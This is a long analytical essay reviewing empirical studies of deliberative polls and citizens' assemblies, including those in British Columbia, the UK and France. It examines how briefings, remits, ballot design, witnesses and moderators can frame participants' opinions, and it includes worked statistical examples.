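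Participants answered 73% of these questions correctly on average, when guessing would have given 25%. Only 43 of the 554 participants had perfect scores, so most had room to improve. Face-to-face discussion added 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 1.7, and online discussion subtracted 0.4, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95% confidence intervals, about −2 to 5 and −4 to 3, include zero but are narrow enough to exclude a large benefit from discussion. These estimates apply to participants whom the researchers had not also reminded, with flags and name tags, to think like citizens. Among those who got the reminders, people who talked face to face scored an estimated 3.6 points lower than people who thought alone.

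*Response to ‘Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project’* summarizes the findings as showing that discussion did not add substantially to the change in people's policy views, and that those who only read and thought changed theirs too.

The quiz drew on government reports, think-tank papers and expert testimony, so it couldn't measure what a participant learned from a parent in her group about how a school closure had affected his children. People may also read carefully because they expect a discussion, as Muhlberger and Weber acknowledge. Everyone in Pittsburgh had signed up for a deliberation project, including those who ended up thinking alone. If a city dropped the discussion and just mailed out the briefing, people might not read it. Discussion can also have effects that a quiz doesn't measure. Using a similar comparison, Michael Morrell found in 2005 that discussion raised people's confidence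 in their own political competence and reading did not.

Average opinion is also a poor test of whether talking removes framing effects, because a framing gap can close without changing the average. The Pittsburgh result is therefore compatible with a high R. It is less reassuring about B, because it suggests that people get much of what they learn directly from the organizers' material.

Through discussion, people who skipped the reading may still adopt the conclusions of those who did it. Muhlberger and Weber estimated how far participants moved toward the final opinions of others in their group. On school closures, they moved 39% of the way toward members who scored well on the quiz and only 7% of the way toward those who scored badly. On other policies the contrast was smaller, and statistical tests could not rule out chance. Because group members influence one another, it is also hard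 to establish who influenced whom.

Some newer and much larger studies lack a group that only reads. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online deliberative polls with 6,342 and 1,529 respondents. They measured how much the order of respondents, from most opposed to most supportive, changed on each question. The order changed more among people who deliberated than among a control group on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. But the control group received no briefing, so either reading or talking could explain the difference.

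In a third event, Goyal and colleagues had a language model classify 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and this held almost as strongly for members who said nothing on the topic. That suggests listening to one another influenced people. But the first survey came before the briefing. If a group happened to include several people whom the briefing had persuaded, they would speak in favor of the proposal and report more support at the end, even if the conversation changed nobody's mind.

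A better design would have three groups: one that receives no information, one that receives information alone, and one that receives information and deliberates. A 2024 experiment by Maier and Bächtiger on voting rights for non-citizens in Germany used this design, and Ryan and Tabero (2025) have built on it with an experiment on online deliberation. However, the deliberation in the German experiment was minimal, because participants responded to a set of arguments rather than spending a weekend in discussion with strangers.

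### Papers in the mail and papers in the room

In New Haven, the briefing had almost no effect on opinions about revenue sharing until people met, while in Pittsburgh, reading produced about as much learning without discussion as with it. The results may differ because the Pittsburgh participants had 40 minutes set aside for reading, while those in New Haven received their papers at home. O'Flynn and Sood report that a sizable share of participants in deliberative polls admit to not finishing the briefing, and the true share is probably larger.

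The New Haven quiz supports this explanation. People who discussed revenue sharing second gained 25 percentage points on that topic over the whole event, but only 6 of those points (about a quarter) came before their session on it. People who discussed the airport second gained about 15 points on that topic, 9 of them (60%) before their session. O'Flynn and Sood estimate that roughly two-thirds of such learning usually happens before the small groups meet. The New Haven figures are rough because the quiz had only two questions on each topic.

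The studies are consistent if people change their minds because they pay close attention to information, whether from a document or an expert. There is less evidence that conversation by itself changes average opinion, but it does seem to affect which facts people learn. According to research that O'Flynn and Sood review, people who read a balanced briefing mostly learn the facts that suit their existing views, and small-group discussion largely corrects this. A total quiz score would not show the improvement, because every fact counts the same whichever side it supports.

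### Whether learning more means judging better

Defenders of deliberative polls answer the worry about who writes the material by arguing that people change their views because they learn about the issue. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in their 2002 article on deliberative polling in Britain, found that the participants who knew most at the end tended to have changed their views most, and Farrar and colleagues cite this as a sign that learning drives the change. If so, it matters less whether people learn by reading or talking.

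Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define what a better opinion would be. A person's full-consideration attitude, A\*, is the attitude she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the appropriateness of her actual attitude A is

α = 1 − |A − A\*|.

They concede that nobody ever knows A\*. They also distinguish between the accuracy of what someone believes about an issue and its balance, meaning whether it includes a fair share of what favors each side. A factual quiz measures accuracy, but knowledge must also be balanced to lead to better opinions.

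Suppose ten facts bear on a proposal, five favorable and five unfavorable. Each person's support starts at .5, rises by .1 for every favorable fact she knows, and falls by .1 for every unfavorable one. Someone who knew all ten would be at .5, so A\* is .5. Two people who know none of the facts receive a one-sided briefing, and two who already know three favorable facts receive a balanced one.

| Reader | Facts known before (for, against) | Support before | Facts known after (for, against) | Support after |
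|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided briefing, careful reader | 0, 0 | .5 | 4, 0 | .9 |
| One-sided briefing, skimmer | 0, 0 | .5 | 1, 0 | .6 |
| Balanced briefing, careful reader | 3, 0 | .8 | 5, 5 | .5 |
| Balanced briefing, skimmer | 3, 0 | .8 | 3, 1 | .7 |

The careful reader learns more and changes her opinion more under either briefing, and everything she learns is true. But the balanced briefing raises her α from .7 to 1, while the one-sided briefing lowers it from 1 to .6. We can't distinguish these cases from a correlation between learning and opinion change.

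The New Haven quiz had two questions on revenue sharing. One asked whether state law allows towns to share property-tax revenue, which it does. The other asked which towns have the lowest tax rates, and the answer is those with the most valuable property. Supporters of sharing would readily cite both facts, and participants moved toward sharing as they learned them. The quiz didn't ask, for example, how much revenue a prosperous town would lose, so the scores can't show whether participants learned that too. None of this shows that the briefing or the experts were slanted.

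Random assignment rules out the explanation that keen participants both learn more and change their opinions more because they are keen. In New Haven, a randomly chosen half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first. They learned more about it by the middle survey than the other half did (a gain of 40 points compared with 6) and changed their opinions more. The session must have caused both differences, but the learning may not have caused the change of opinion. The session could have taught people facts while an eloquent panelist or the group's approval persuaded them.

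Surveying people repeatedly until their opinions settle would not help much. O'Flynn and Sood suggest this as a way to judge whether participants are approaching fully informed opinions, but they add that if the information is unbalanced, opinions may stop moving because one-sided persuasion has had its full effect. A better test would be to give randomly chosen groups different selections of true facts and see whether they still reached similar conclusions. None of the studies above did this. Defenders can reply that advisory boards already check the briefing for balance. If the boards do that well, it is much safer to infer better judgment from learning, but the inference then depends on the boards' work and not on the quiz scores.

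## How the official question, the list of options and the final ballot set limits

An advisory board can check a briefing's balance only against the question the organizers have chosen. If the question is how to cut emissions to zero by 2050, a briefing can pass without mentioning a 2040 target. Besides this question, or remit, the organizers usually set the options that members consider and the wording of the final ballot or questionnaire.

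Members are free to object to the official question, the list of options or the final ballot, but the organizers have invited the witnesses, planned the timetable and printed the ballot on the assumption that nobody will. A member who objects therefore has no expert evidence to cite and little time to persuade others, and the ballot may have no line where those who are persuaded can record their agreement.

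### What a remit leaves out

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, made up of 160 randomly chosen citizens and a chair, eleven months to consider how the province elects its legislature. The assembly's *Terms of Reference and Duties of the Chair* required it to recommend either keeping the existing system or adopting another. Members could consider only how ballots become seats, and any new system had to fit the Canadian constitution and Westminster-style parliamentary government. The government adopted these limits from a proposal by an adviser, Gordon Gibson, according to the assembly's *Summary of Recommendations*. *What is the scope of the Assembly's mandate?* (2003), an official answer for the public, listed campaign finance, electoral boundaries, voting machines and campaign advertising among the subjects that members would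 not examine.

At 50 hearings and in 1,603 written submissions, the public brought up other subjects anyway, such as falling turnout, access to their representatives, the way parties nominate candidates, and the inclusion of women, First Nations peoples and minorities. In their final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), members explained that they had chosen not to debate these issues at length because they lay outside the mandate.

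A common complaint was that political parties had too much power over representatives and voters. More open nominations, new parliamentary rules or limits on donations might all reduce that power. The assembly's members wrote that the solution was a different electoral system, which was the only kind of solution they had authority to recommend. They may have been right, but even a good discussion of electoral systems could not establish that. The assembly's work is good evidence of which voting system informed citizens preferred, but much weaker evidence that they would have chosen electoral reform over other ways of reducing the parties' power.

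Climate Assembly UK had a far wider subject but also a fixed premise. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, and 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The question did not cover whether to reach net zero or by when. Parliament had put the target into law in June 2019. In their foreword to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, the committee chairs called that the easy part and working out how to get there the hard part.

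The committees also decided which topics mattered least. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, report that the committees told the organizers what to drop if time ran short, including freight transport, direct industrial emissions and emissions from goods made abroad for Britain. Some members noticed the gaps and asked why freight was missing. The lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time, which was true but left out that the committees had chosen in advance what to drop.

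On the last weekend of Climate Assembly UK, members could propose recommendations of their own, and they passed 39. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed. The assembly reported that slightly more members opposed them than supported them, and the rest were unsure or didn't mind. Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* that nobody had given the members evidence for an earlier date, and everything they had studied for months assumed 2050. The votes therefore don't show whether members would reject a faster timetable after studying the case for one.

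The same assembly made fairness one of its main principles, although the question didn't mention it. Members could therefore add a consideration that the remit had left out. This was much easier than reopening the target, because they could apply fairness to every policy under discussion but would have needed new evidence about all of them to consider a different date. Demski and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the experts may have introduced fairness.

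Members of Scotland's Climate Assembly, which began later in 2020, were asked how Scotland should change to tackle the climate emergency in an effective and fair way. This question was looser because it set no date, so members could argue for moving faster without disputing it. It also made fairness part of the task from the start. But it still frames the issue by presupposing that there is an emergency and that Scotland should change, which is awkward for anyone who thinks existing policy is adequate.

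The question put to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate combined a fixed target with a broader aim. The convention's 150 members met in 2019 and 2020 to decide how France could cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice". A citizens' group, the Gilets Citoyens, had negotiated this question with the government after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The words "at least" gave members room to argue for deeper cuts, and the social-justice clause made it legitimate to ask who would pay for them. Members proposed a law against ecocide and extensive regulation of advertising.

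Demski and colleagues attribute some of this reach to the more open remit. That is plausible, but other differences between the two assemblies could have had the same effect. France spent €5.4 million and Britain £560,000, and the French members had more time. The French members were also more favorable to climate policy than the French public, because the French organizers, unlike the British, had not selected for a balance of attitudes on climate.

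The French question had limits too. Some members of the group on consumption asked whether they could discuss degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink or stop growing. The group's notes described changing the economic system as both a major problem and "utopian". The program provided no organized way to pursue the idea, and it did not appear in the recommendations. We can infer only that nobody helped the members form a view on the economic system, not that they were content with it.

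### Narrow questions and open ones

The British Columbia assembly is also the best argument for a narrow remit. Its members wrote that a focused and clear mandate had helped them finish on time and on budget. They spent six weekends learning about voting systems before starting to choose between them. Climate Assembly UK originally had four weekends for everything from home heating to farming, and Elstub and colleagues quote a member who thought many people ended the day "very confused".

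To cover such a broad subject, the British organizers split members into three topic groups, and on some recommendations only one group voted. A civil servant told Elstub and colleagues that it was hard to convince a minister that a decision carried weight when only 36 or 37 people had voted on it. The members deciding how people should travel also didn't know what another group was deciding about what people should buy. The breadth of the subject caused these problems, but the assembly still lacked the main advantage of an open remit, because members couldn't reconsider the target.

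*Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* (Blue and Dale, 2016) describes two citizens' panels that Blue and Dale helped to organize in the Canadian province of Alberta. The panels show that an open question can have drawbacks. In 2012, 56 residents of Edmonton met for six days to advise the city on an energy plan it was already preparing. The city's discussion paper framed the issue as cutting emissions by changing how the city produces and uses energy. The panel supported the paper's goals and actions by 94%, and the city council later adopted a strategy that included the panel's recommendations. But one facilitator reported that many panelists had wanted more than one side of the story, and some felt that they were supporting an agenda.

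The second panel, on water and climate, had no such plan to respond to. Its sponsor, a local watershed council, gave little guidance, so the organizers offered three accounts of climate change: a problem that people can solve by cutting emissions, an issue of justice, and a force of nature beyond human control. The 33 participants produced recommendations on subjects from emergency planning to urban farming. The council's representative had asked for practical steps the council could take, but many of the recommendations did not fit that request.

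Blue and Dale don't present the two panels as a controlled comparison, and the water panel, which had just one day, might have produced more detail from the same question in six. Opening the remit also didn't free participants from the organizers' influence. When asked at the start, almost two-thirds chose the first account and only two people chose the third. Yet social justice became the overarching theme of the discussion, and Blue and Dale attribute this partly to their own background document and warm-up exercise. There was no control group, so participants might have arrived at social justice anyway, but the result is compatible with frame substitution.

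Officials often prefer narrow questions because they produce answers a government can use. The British and French national climate assemblies don't clearly follow this pattern. The British government gave no formal response to its assembly, even though the assembly's question was precise. France's convention had a more open question, and a 2024 study cited by Demski and colleagues found that France had implemented 20% of its proposals as written or in stronger form and 51% partially or with changes, and had dropped or not yet carried out 22%. President Macron's promise to pass the proposals on "without filter" may have mattered more to this outcome than the openness of the question. Still, the more far-reaching proposals tended to fare worse when the government wrote its climate bill.

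Elstub and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the commissioning authority chooses the broad topic and members narrow it once they have learned the basics. The government would still get advice on something it intends to act on. However, members might spend too long choosing, or choose something the government doesn't care about. Elstub and colleagues do not discuss another difficulty, which is that if members set their priorities after the first weekend, whoever plans that weekend has a good deal of influence over what they choose.

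A narrow remit does less harm when the organizers say openly what it leaves out and why. British Columbia published a list of excluded subjects before the assembly began, so anyone reading the final report could see which alternatives the members hadn't considered. The British members who asked about freight had to discover the omission for themselves.

### Choosing from someone else's list

Even an open remit can come with a short list of options. Blue, in *From Facts to Frames*, warns that public engagement exercises can limit policy simply by giving participants only a few options at the start. Discussion can change which of the listed options people prefer, but it can't show how many would have preferred an option that wasn't listed.

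In the British assembly, the group on land travel ranked three scenarios written by experts, called Fast Action, Change Cars and Driving, and Reducing Travel. Each combined a date for banning new petrol cars with a cut in car use and other features. Votes split evenly between the first two, so the final report combined them, recommending a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2–5% per decade. This became one of the assembly's best-known recommendations, though members had never voted on that combination. Reducing Travel, which lost, included a 10% cut in car use per decade, but we don't know whether members disliked the cut or something else in the scenario.

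One member told Elstub and colleagues about refusing to take part in the first vote on such scenarios because "I didn't own what was being asked of me". Surveys suggest that others had similar but milder feelings. Members rated whether they had influenced the decisions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.12 after the first weekend, when they chose general principles, and 3.01 after the third, when they voted on the experts' scenarios and policies. The third weekend was also when members voted in separate topic groups, so the scenarios may not be the main reason agreement fell.

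The French members wrote most of their own proposals, with help from experts and lawyers. An idea could return after the group had dropped it, as recycling and reuse did in the form of a deposit scheme for glass. But at the end, members had to vote on blocks of proposals instead of on each one. The steering committee had decided this and told them so late that they had little chance to change it.

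A block can pass even if each measure in it lacks majority support. In an invented example, each of five members votes for a block of three measures if they like at least two of them.

| Member | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | For | Against | For |
| B | For | Against | For | For |
| C | Against | For | For | For |
| D | Against | Against | Against | Against |
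| E | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

The French majorities were too large for this to have happened in full. For example, a block of three measures on advertising won 89.6% of the vote. If each supporter liked at least two of the measures, average support for the three was at least about 60% (two-thirds of 89.6%), so they can't all have been unpopular. But the vote would have been the same if every supporter had liked the same two measures and nobody had liked the third. A longer discussion wouldn't help an observer tell whether this happened, because the ballot didn't record support for each measure.

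British members did vote on policies one at a time, which avoids this problem but may inflate agreement. They said whether they agreed that each policy "should be part of how the UK gets to net zero", and could agree to as many as they liked. The travel group considered 15 policies, and agreement was very widespread. Demski and colleagues raise the possibility of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents. It's also easy to agree that something should be part of a plan when agreeing doesn't require giving up anything else.

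The British Columbia assembly decided in stages. Members first identified three values: proportional results, local representation and voter choice. They then worked out two alternatives in detail: the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, and a mixed-member proportional system. Members preferred the transferable vote by 123 to 31. The next day they compared it with the existing system, then voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system and 146 to 7 to recommend the transferable vote.

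The order of these votes probably made no difference. The transferable vote won both comparisons easily, and an option that beats each of its rivals head-to-head will win whichever pair comes first, if people vote for what they prefer. The earlier decision to develop just two alternatives could have mattered more, because no later vote could select a system the members had already dropped. But the members made that decision themselves, after months of studying the possibilities.

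### Asking the same question twice

Organizers of deliberative polls usually ask participants the same questions in the same words before and after the event. If they changed the wording, they couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or were responding to the new words.

Let a₀ be average opinion before deliberation and a₁ average opinion afterward, and suppose that the wording pushes the average answer up by b on both occasions. The measured change is

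(a₁ + b) − (a₀ + b) = a₁ − a₀.

The effect of the wording cancels out of the change. But it's still there in both answers, including the final one, which is the figure that a government will probably read as the public's considered opinion. If deliberation weakens the wording effect from b₀ to b₁, it doesn't even cancel, and the measured change becomes

(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀).

On the question about extremist speakers, many more people would "not allow" a speech than would "forbid" it. This table uses invented figures for the percentage of people who would stop the speech.

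| | Asked about "not allowing" | Asked about "forbidding" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| After, if the wording matters as much as before | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| After, if the wording no longer matters | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, a poll with either wording would correctly show that support for stopping the speech had fallen by 10 points, but not that participants were still as sensitive to the wording as before. In the third row, deliberation has eliminated the wording effect, but a poll that asked about "not allowing" would show a 20-point fall, and one that asked about "forbidding" would show no change. Organizers who asked about "forbidding" might conclude that the weekend had achieved nothing.

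To distinguish these cases, the organizers could randomly assign participants to one of two equivalent wordings in the closing survey and compare the answers. If they had also split the opening survey this way, they could calculate how much the gap between the two wordings had shrunk. Drawing new halves for the closing survey would be best, since people who see the same wording twice may remember and repeat their first answer. Splitting a control group in the same way would show whether the gap shrinks merely because people answer a second time.

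Price and Na's experiment in Philadelphia came close to this design. Its results were mixed, which is a reason not to assume that the effect of wording has disappeared by the final survey.

Such a survey is much cheaper than testing two briefings, because it needs only two versions of a questionnaire and each person can be randomized individually. But it needs a fairly large sample. When opinion is close to evenly divided, the margin of error on the gap between the two versions is about ±20 percentage points in a citizens' assembly of 100, ±11 with 300 participants, and ±5 with 1,500, as in some online deliberative polls. A survey of a small assembly could therefore detect a very strong wording effect but could not rule out a moderate one, though combining several questions would help.

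A gap between answers to the two wordings counts against the participants only if the wordings are equivalent, which rules out pairs such as "poor people" and "welfare". Even with no gap, the organizers' frame could still be influencing participants, since they could all have adopted the briefing's definition of the issue so firmly that the wording of the last question no longer affects them.

An official ballot is harder to split into differently worded versions, because members have to know that they are all voting on the same proposal. Organizers could instead test the wording in an anonymous survey shortly before the vote, while there is still time to change it. A survey could also test the wording of a referendum question. The question British Columbia's voters were due to answer in May 2005 was whether the province should change to the transferable vote "as recommended by the Citizens'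 Assembly on Electoral Reform". That phrase is accurate, and it is useful to voters who have never heard of the transferable vote, but it also puts an endorsement on the ballot. A survey that left the phrase out for half its respondents could have estimated how many votes the phrase would add.

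## Briefing papers, witnesses and moderators as sources of a new frame

After organizers settle the question, they choose the briefing papers, witnesses and moderators. Most safeguards at this stage are meant to balance the arguments, but balanced arguments can still replace one frame with another if both sides define the problem the same way.

### How organizers write and check a briefing

The organizers of a deliberative poll or a partner organization usually draft the briefing. It gives some background and a few facts, and divides the possible policies into several approaches, often listing the arguments for and against each in separate columns. People with opposing interests then check the draft, and each has a strong incentive to make their own side's column accurate and persuasive.

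Citizens' juries have a similar safeguard. The Jefferson Center, an American organization that registered "Citizens Jury" as a brand, recommends an advisory committee of 4 to 10 people with different views. The committee helps identify the main aspects of the issue and advises on the jury's question, agenda and witnesses. It therefore has some influence over the frame as well as the arguments, but the organizers can ignore its advice.

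Consulting a wide range of organizations doesn't always settle whether a briefing is fair. In 2010, the nonprofit AmericaSpeaks held public forums on the federal budget. The economist Dean Baker criticized the discussion materials, pointed to a prominent conservative funder and called the forums a "propaganda exercise", according to Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010). Esterling, one of the forums' evaluators, replied that diverse organizations had helped develop the materials, but Good Authority's *Final thoughts on the America Speaks forums* treated the question of bias as open. Groups that disagree about whether to cut the deficit by raising taxes or cutting spending could all approve a briefing that treats the deficit as urgent, but someone who doesn't think it is urgent would still find the briefing slanted.

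### Looking for a frame in a balanced document

In *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, Barisione (2012) proposes a way to find such shared premises. He says a deliberative frame defines what the issue is about, what is at stake and which options exist, and thereby suggests a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. He argues that a frame can determine the outcome even if the procedure has no visible flaw, no participant notices the frame and no organizer intends to influence anyone. Asking organizers about their motives would therefore be a poor way to detect a frame.

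In his method, deliberative frame analysis, a researcher first examines who promotes and pays for the event, where it takes place, and which experts and interest groups the organizers invite. This gives the general framework, or "meta-frame". The researcher then reads the briefing closely, from its title and opening statements to its final questions, and notes the writers' selection of facts, policies and arguments, their word choice and metaphors, and the number of arguments on each side.

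Barisione applied the method to the pensions section of the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, the 2007 deliberative poll that brought 367 citizens from 27 countries to Brussels for two days.

| Element | What Barisione found |
|---|---|
| Organizers | Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration, initiated and coordinated the event and wrote the first draft |
| Reviewers | Members of four of the European Parliament's eight political groups, along with several think tanks and other organizations |
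| Place | Offices of the European institutions |
| Opening | Europe is ageing, which will have "serious implications for the economy" because fewer workers will support pensioners |
| Facts | The share of people of working age is falling, and the population is getting older |
| Final questions | One about costs and taxes, one about poverty among the elderly |
| Options | Four "solutions", one demographic (such as more births or immigration) and three that would leave pensioners worse off |
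| Arguments | 18 in total, of which only the last four raise justice, human costs or personal risk |

The briefing gave arguments for and against every option, so it would pass an ordinary check for balance. Barisione accepts that the presentation was formally correct, but he objects that nearly all the arguments treated pensions as a question of what Europe could afford. He calls this an "economic consequences" frame and thinks it presented raising the retirement age as an unavoidable sacrifice.

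An argument that later retirement would do little to improve public finances is a counter-argument within that frame. A counter-frame would start from a different question, perhaps what a society owes people who have done heavy manual work for 40 years. The briefing mentioned workers who need to retire early because of pressure or physical demands, but only in one sentence among the last four arguments, after readers had learned to think of pensions as a cost.

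Barisione's evidence about the setting is less convincing. He suggests that none of the four political groups held views the European Commission would have considered illegitimate, but the eurosceptic Jens-Peter Bonde was among the politicians who scrutinized the text. Still, Bonde's presence wouldn't necessarily have protected participants from an economic frame on pensions, because opposing the European Union's powers doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of retirement.

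### Better arguments or a one-sided frame

Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% of participants before the event to 42% afterward, the largest shift on any of the poll's dozens of opinion questions. The share strongly in favor did not change, while the shares unsure and moderately in favor grew. Correct answers to nine factual questions about the issues also rose, from 39% to 55%.

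Either the frame or the arguments may have caused the fall in opposition. If the workforce is shrinking relative to the number of pensioners, someone who learns this has a good reason to accept later retirement. Barisione acknowledges that both explanations predict the same shift, that his method doesn't measure the effect of a frame, and that only an experiment could separate the two. He claims only that the event "seriously violated" the conditions for a fair contest between arguments.

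That conclusion is still too strong to draw from a few pages of text. The briefing did mention unfairness and poverty, and participants had two days to say more about them. Barisione can't tell whether they did, because he analyzed the documents afterward and did not observe the discussions. He also already knew the results when he examined this topic, the one with the largest shift. In a more demanding test, several people would rate the frames in the briefing's sections on every topic without knowing how opinions had moved. If opinions had shifted most on topics with a single dominant frame, that would support his argument but not prove that the frame caused the shifts.

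The poll's other headline result was that participants resisted enlarging the European Union, which a think tank committed to integration seems unlikely to have sought. But this is only weak evidence against Barisione, because some people who want closer integration also oppose enlargement, and a frame doesn't have to favor what its writers want.

Goyal and colleagues provide some support for the explanation based on better arguments. In the online discussions they analyzed, participants' expressed support for a proposal predicted a shift toward it more strongly when they justified that support well. The novelty of their arguments made no such difference. This suggests that people respond to good reasons. However, a briefing supplies reasons for some positions and not others, so participants will often find it easier to justify an argument that fits its frame.

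Tomorrow's Europe could have run an experiment in which half the discussion groups received the existing briefing and the other half received one that gave the same facts about ageing but opened with what workers are owed and put the arguments about justice first. The difference between the two halves' final opinions would have been B, the briefing gap. With 367 participants, the margin of error on B would have been about ±10 percentage points if their answers were independent, or about ±13 if people in groups of 15 influenced one another modestly (an intraclass correlation of .05). The experiment could therefore have shown whether the choice of frame accounted for most of a 24-point shift, but it could easily have missed an effect of 8 points.

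### Whether polls lean the same way

If organizers repeatedly built their own politics into briefings, opinions might move in the same political direction in poll after poll. The judge Richard Posner suspected the deliberative democracy movement of wanting particular political outcomes, and called it "a power grab by the articulate class".

Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger looked for such a pattern in 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia, Denmark and elsewhere. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated each statement on five values: liberalism, cosmopolitanism, sustainability, egalitarianism and collectivism. The researchers then tested whether support rose more for statements that scored highly on each value.

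Liberalism had almost no correlation with opinion change (r = .02). The correlations for cosmopolitanism (.21), egalitarianism (.17) and collectivism (.11) were positive but small. Even cosmopolitanism accounted for only about 4% of the variation in opinion change (.21 squared). Gastil and colleagues tested five values with a lenient threshold for significance (p < .10), so there was roughly a 40% chance of at least one apparent pattern even if none existed. The article gives a one-tailed p-value of .09 for collectivism, but a correlation of .11 among 65 statements has a p-value of about .19, so one of the article's figures is probably a misprint.

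A stronger pattern appeared among 25 statements of factual belief, such as the claim that more free trade means more jobs. Opinion change on these correlated at .43 with cosmopolitanism and .53 with collectivism. This is worth following up, because a briefing's selection of facts should affect beliefs about how the world works more directly than it affects values. But the researchers decided to analyze these statements separately only after seeing their preliminary results, and there were only 25 of them.

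The absence of a left-right pattern is reasonable evidence against a large and consistent political bias, but weak evidence about frame substitution in any one poll. Suppose half of all briefings push opinion 10 points to the left and half push it 10 points to the right. The average across polls would show no bias, even though every organizer had changed the result. A consistent shift in one direction wouldn't prove bias, because informed people might really be more cosmopolitan.

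*Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* defends deliberative polls on more general grounds. It answers the political scientist Arthur Lupia by distinguishing the polls from trial juries, the source of much of the evidence about harmful group dynamics. Fishkin and Luskin point out that juries are under pressure to reach a verdict, are usually less diverse and have less assurance of balance. This is a good reason not to expect the same group dynamics in a deliberative poll, but it doesn't answer Barisione's objection, because he accepts that the arguments were formally balanced and denies that this is enough.

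Fishkin and Luskin admitted that they had been slow to release their data, partly because they wanted to analyze it first. Gastil and colleagues had to rely on a public list that contained only statements on which opinion had changed significantly, so they couldn't calculate how often deliberation left opinions unchanged. In openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls*, Lupia urged organizers to commit in advance to credible measures of how representative their samples were. Organizers could do the same for framing by publishing the frames they had considered, and their reasons for leaving any out, before the event.

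### Witnesses

Reviewers can read a briefing before participants see it, but they can't know exactly how a witness will answer a juror's question. Witnesses also bring their own view of what matters, and jurors may find it harder to disagree with an expert they have just met than with the same claim in a leaflet.

In *Experts and evidence*, Roberts et al. (2020) studied this part of the process in three Scottish citizens' juries on onshore wind farms. These were the same juries in which the information phase changed opinions most. Forty-seven people took part, and each jury met on two Saturdays a few weeks apart between November 2013 and February 2014. The juries considered what the key principles for deciding about wind farm development should be, and why. Witnesses presented evidence and argued for competing positions on the first day, and the jurors deliberated on the second.

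Roberts et al. point out that researchers know little about which kinds of evidence and witness best help jurors deliberate, and warn that poor handling of either can leave a mini-public highly open to manipulation. ClimateXChange's *Experts and evidence in public decision making* (2017), a review of ten deliberative processes, raises the same problems of choosing witnesses and presenting evidence, and adds that the process must be fair to the witnesses too. Unfairness is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because experts who expect it may refuse to appear, and jurors then hear only from those who accept.

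Drury, Elstub and colleagues analyzed the arguments in the Scottish juries and found that jurors largely took arguments about the environment and health as given, but compared social-scientific evidence about economics with what they knew about their own area. Someone who lives near a wind farm may know whether local firms got work from it, but probably can't check an estimate of the carbon emissions it avoids. Deferring to a reliable expert on such a question is sensible, but it also means that jurors are least able to challenge a witness's frame on the subjects they have least experience of.

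A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents can still present an issue in a single frame. A jury considering a wind farm might hear a developer who says turbines create jobs and a hotel owner who says they drive away tourists. The witnesses disagree, but both treat wind power as a question about the local economy. A second developer and a second hotel owner would give the jury more evidence but not another frame. A witness who wanted the community to own the turbines might introduce one, even if that witness supported the same wind farm as the developer.

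The order of witnesses could matter too, because the first may establish what the later ones have to answer. Organizers running several juries on the same question could test this by reversing the order in half of them. Three juries, as in Scotland, would be far too few, because any effect might just as well come from differences between the towns or between the groups of 15 to 18 jurors.

### Moderators who take sides

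The moderators of a deliberative poll are supposed to keep their opinions to themselves. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when moderators voice theirs. In 2007, 107 students in a political science class at Yale discussed two decisions about their coursework in 24 small groups and then voted by secret ballot. The majority's choice bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

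Groups of students first spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. They then spent 15 minutes on whether to have a single final exam covering the whole course or a midterm and a less comprehensive final. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned each group's moderator to be neutral or to favor one option. Partisan moderators read three scripted statements supporting their option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Neutral moderators also read three statements but expressed no opinion.

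The table gives the approximate percentage of students who voted for one option in each discussion, calculated from the results with neutral moderators and the estimated effects of partisan ones.

| Moderator | One short and one long paper | Midterm and final |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the other option | 3 | 74 |
| Neutral | 17 | 94 |
| Argued for this option | 38 | 100 |
| Gap between the two partisan scripts | 35 | 26 |

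The gaps in the bottom row resemble B, except that they compare moderators instead of briefings. They are large given that the moderators used only a few sentences and some nodding, especially since the moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralyzed. However, most students in both discussions favored the same option from the start, which left little room to increase its support, and only the effects of arguing for the unpopular options were reliably different from zero.

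The estimates are also less precise than they appear. Spada and Vreeland formed the groups of students at random and so did not adjust their standard errors for grouping. But they assigned moderators to whole groups, and students who discuss something together may end up voting alike. If the intraclass correlation were .2, the standard errors should be about 30% larger. The effect of arguing for the long paper would then fall just short of conventional significance in the simplest analysis, but would probably remain significant after adjusting for what students wanted beforehand.

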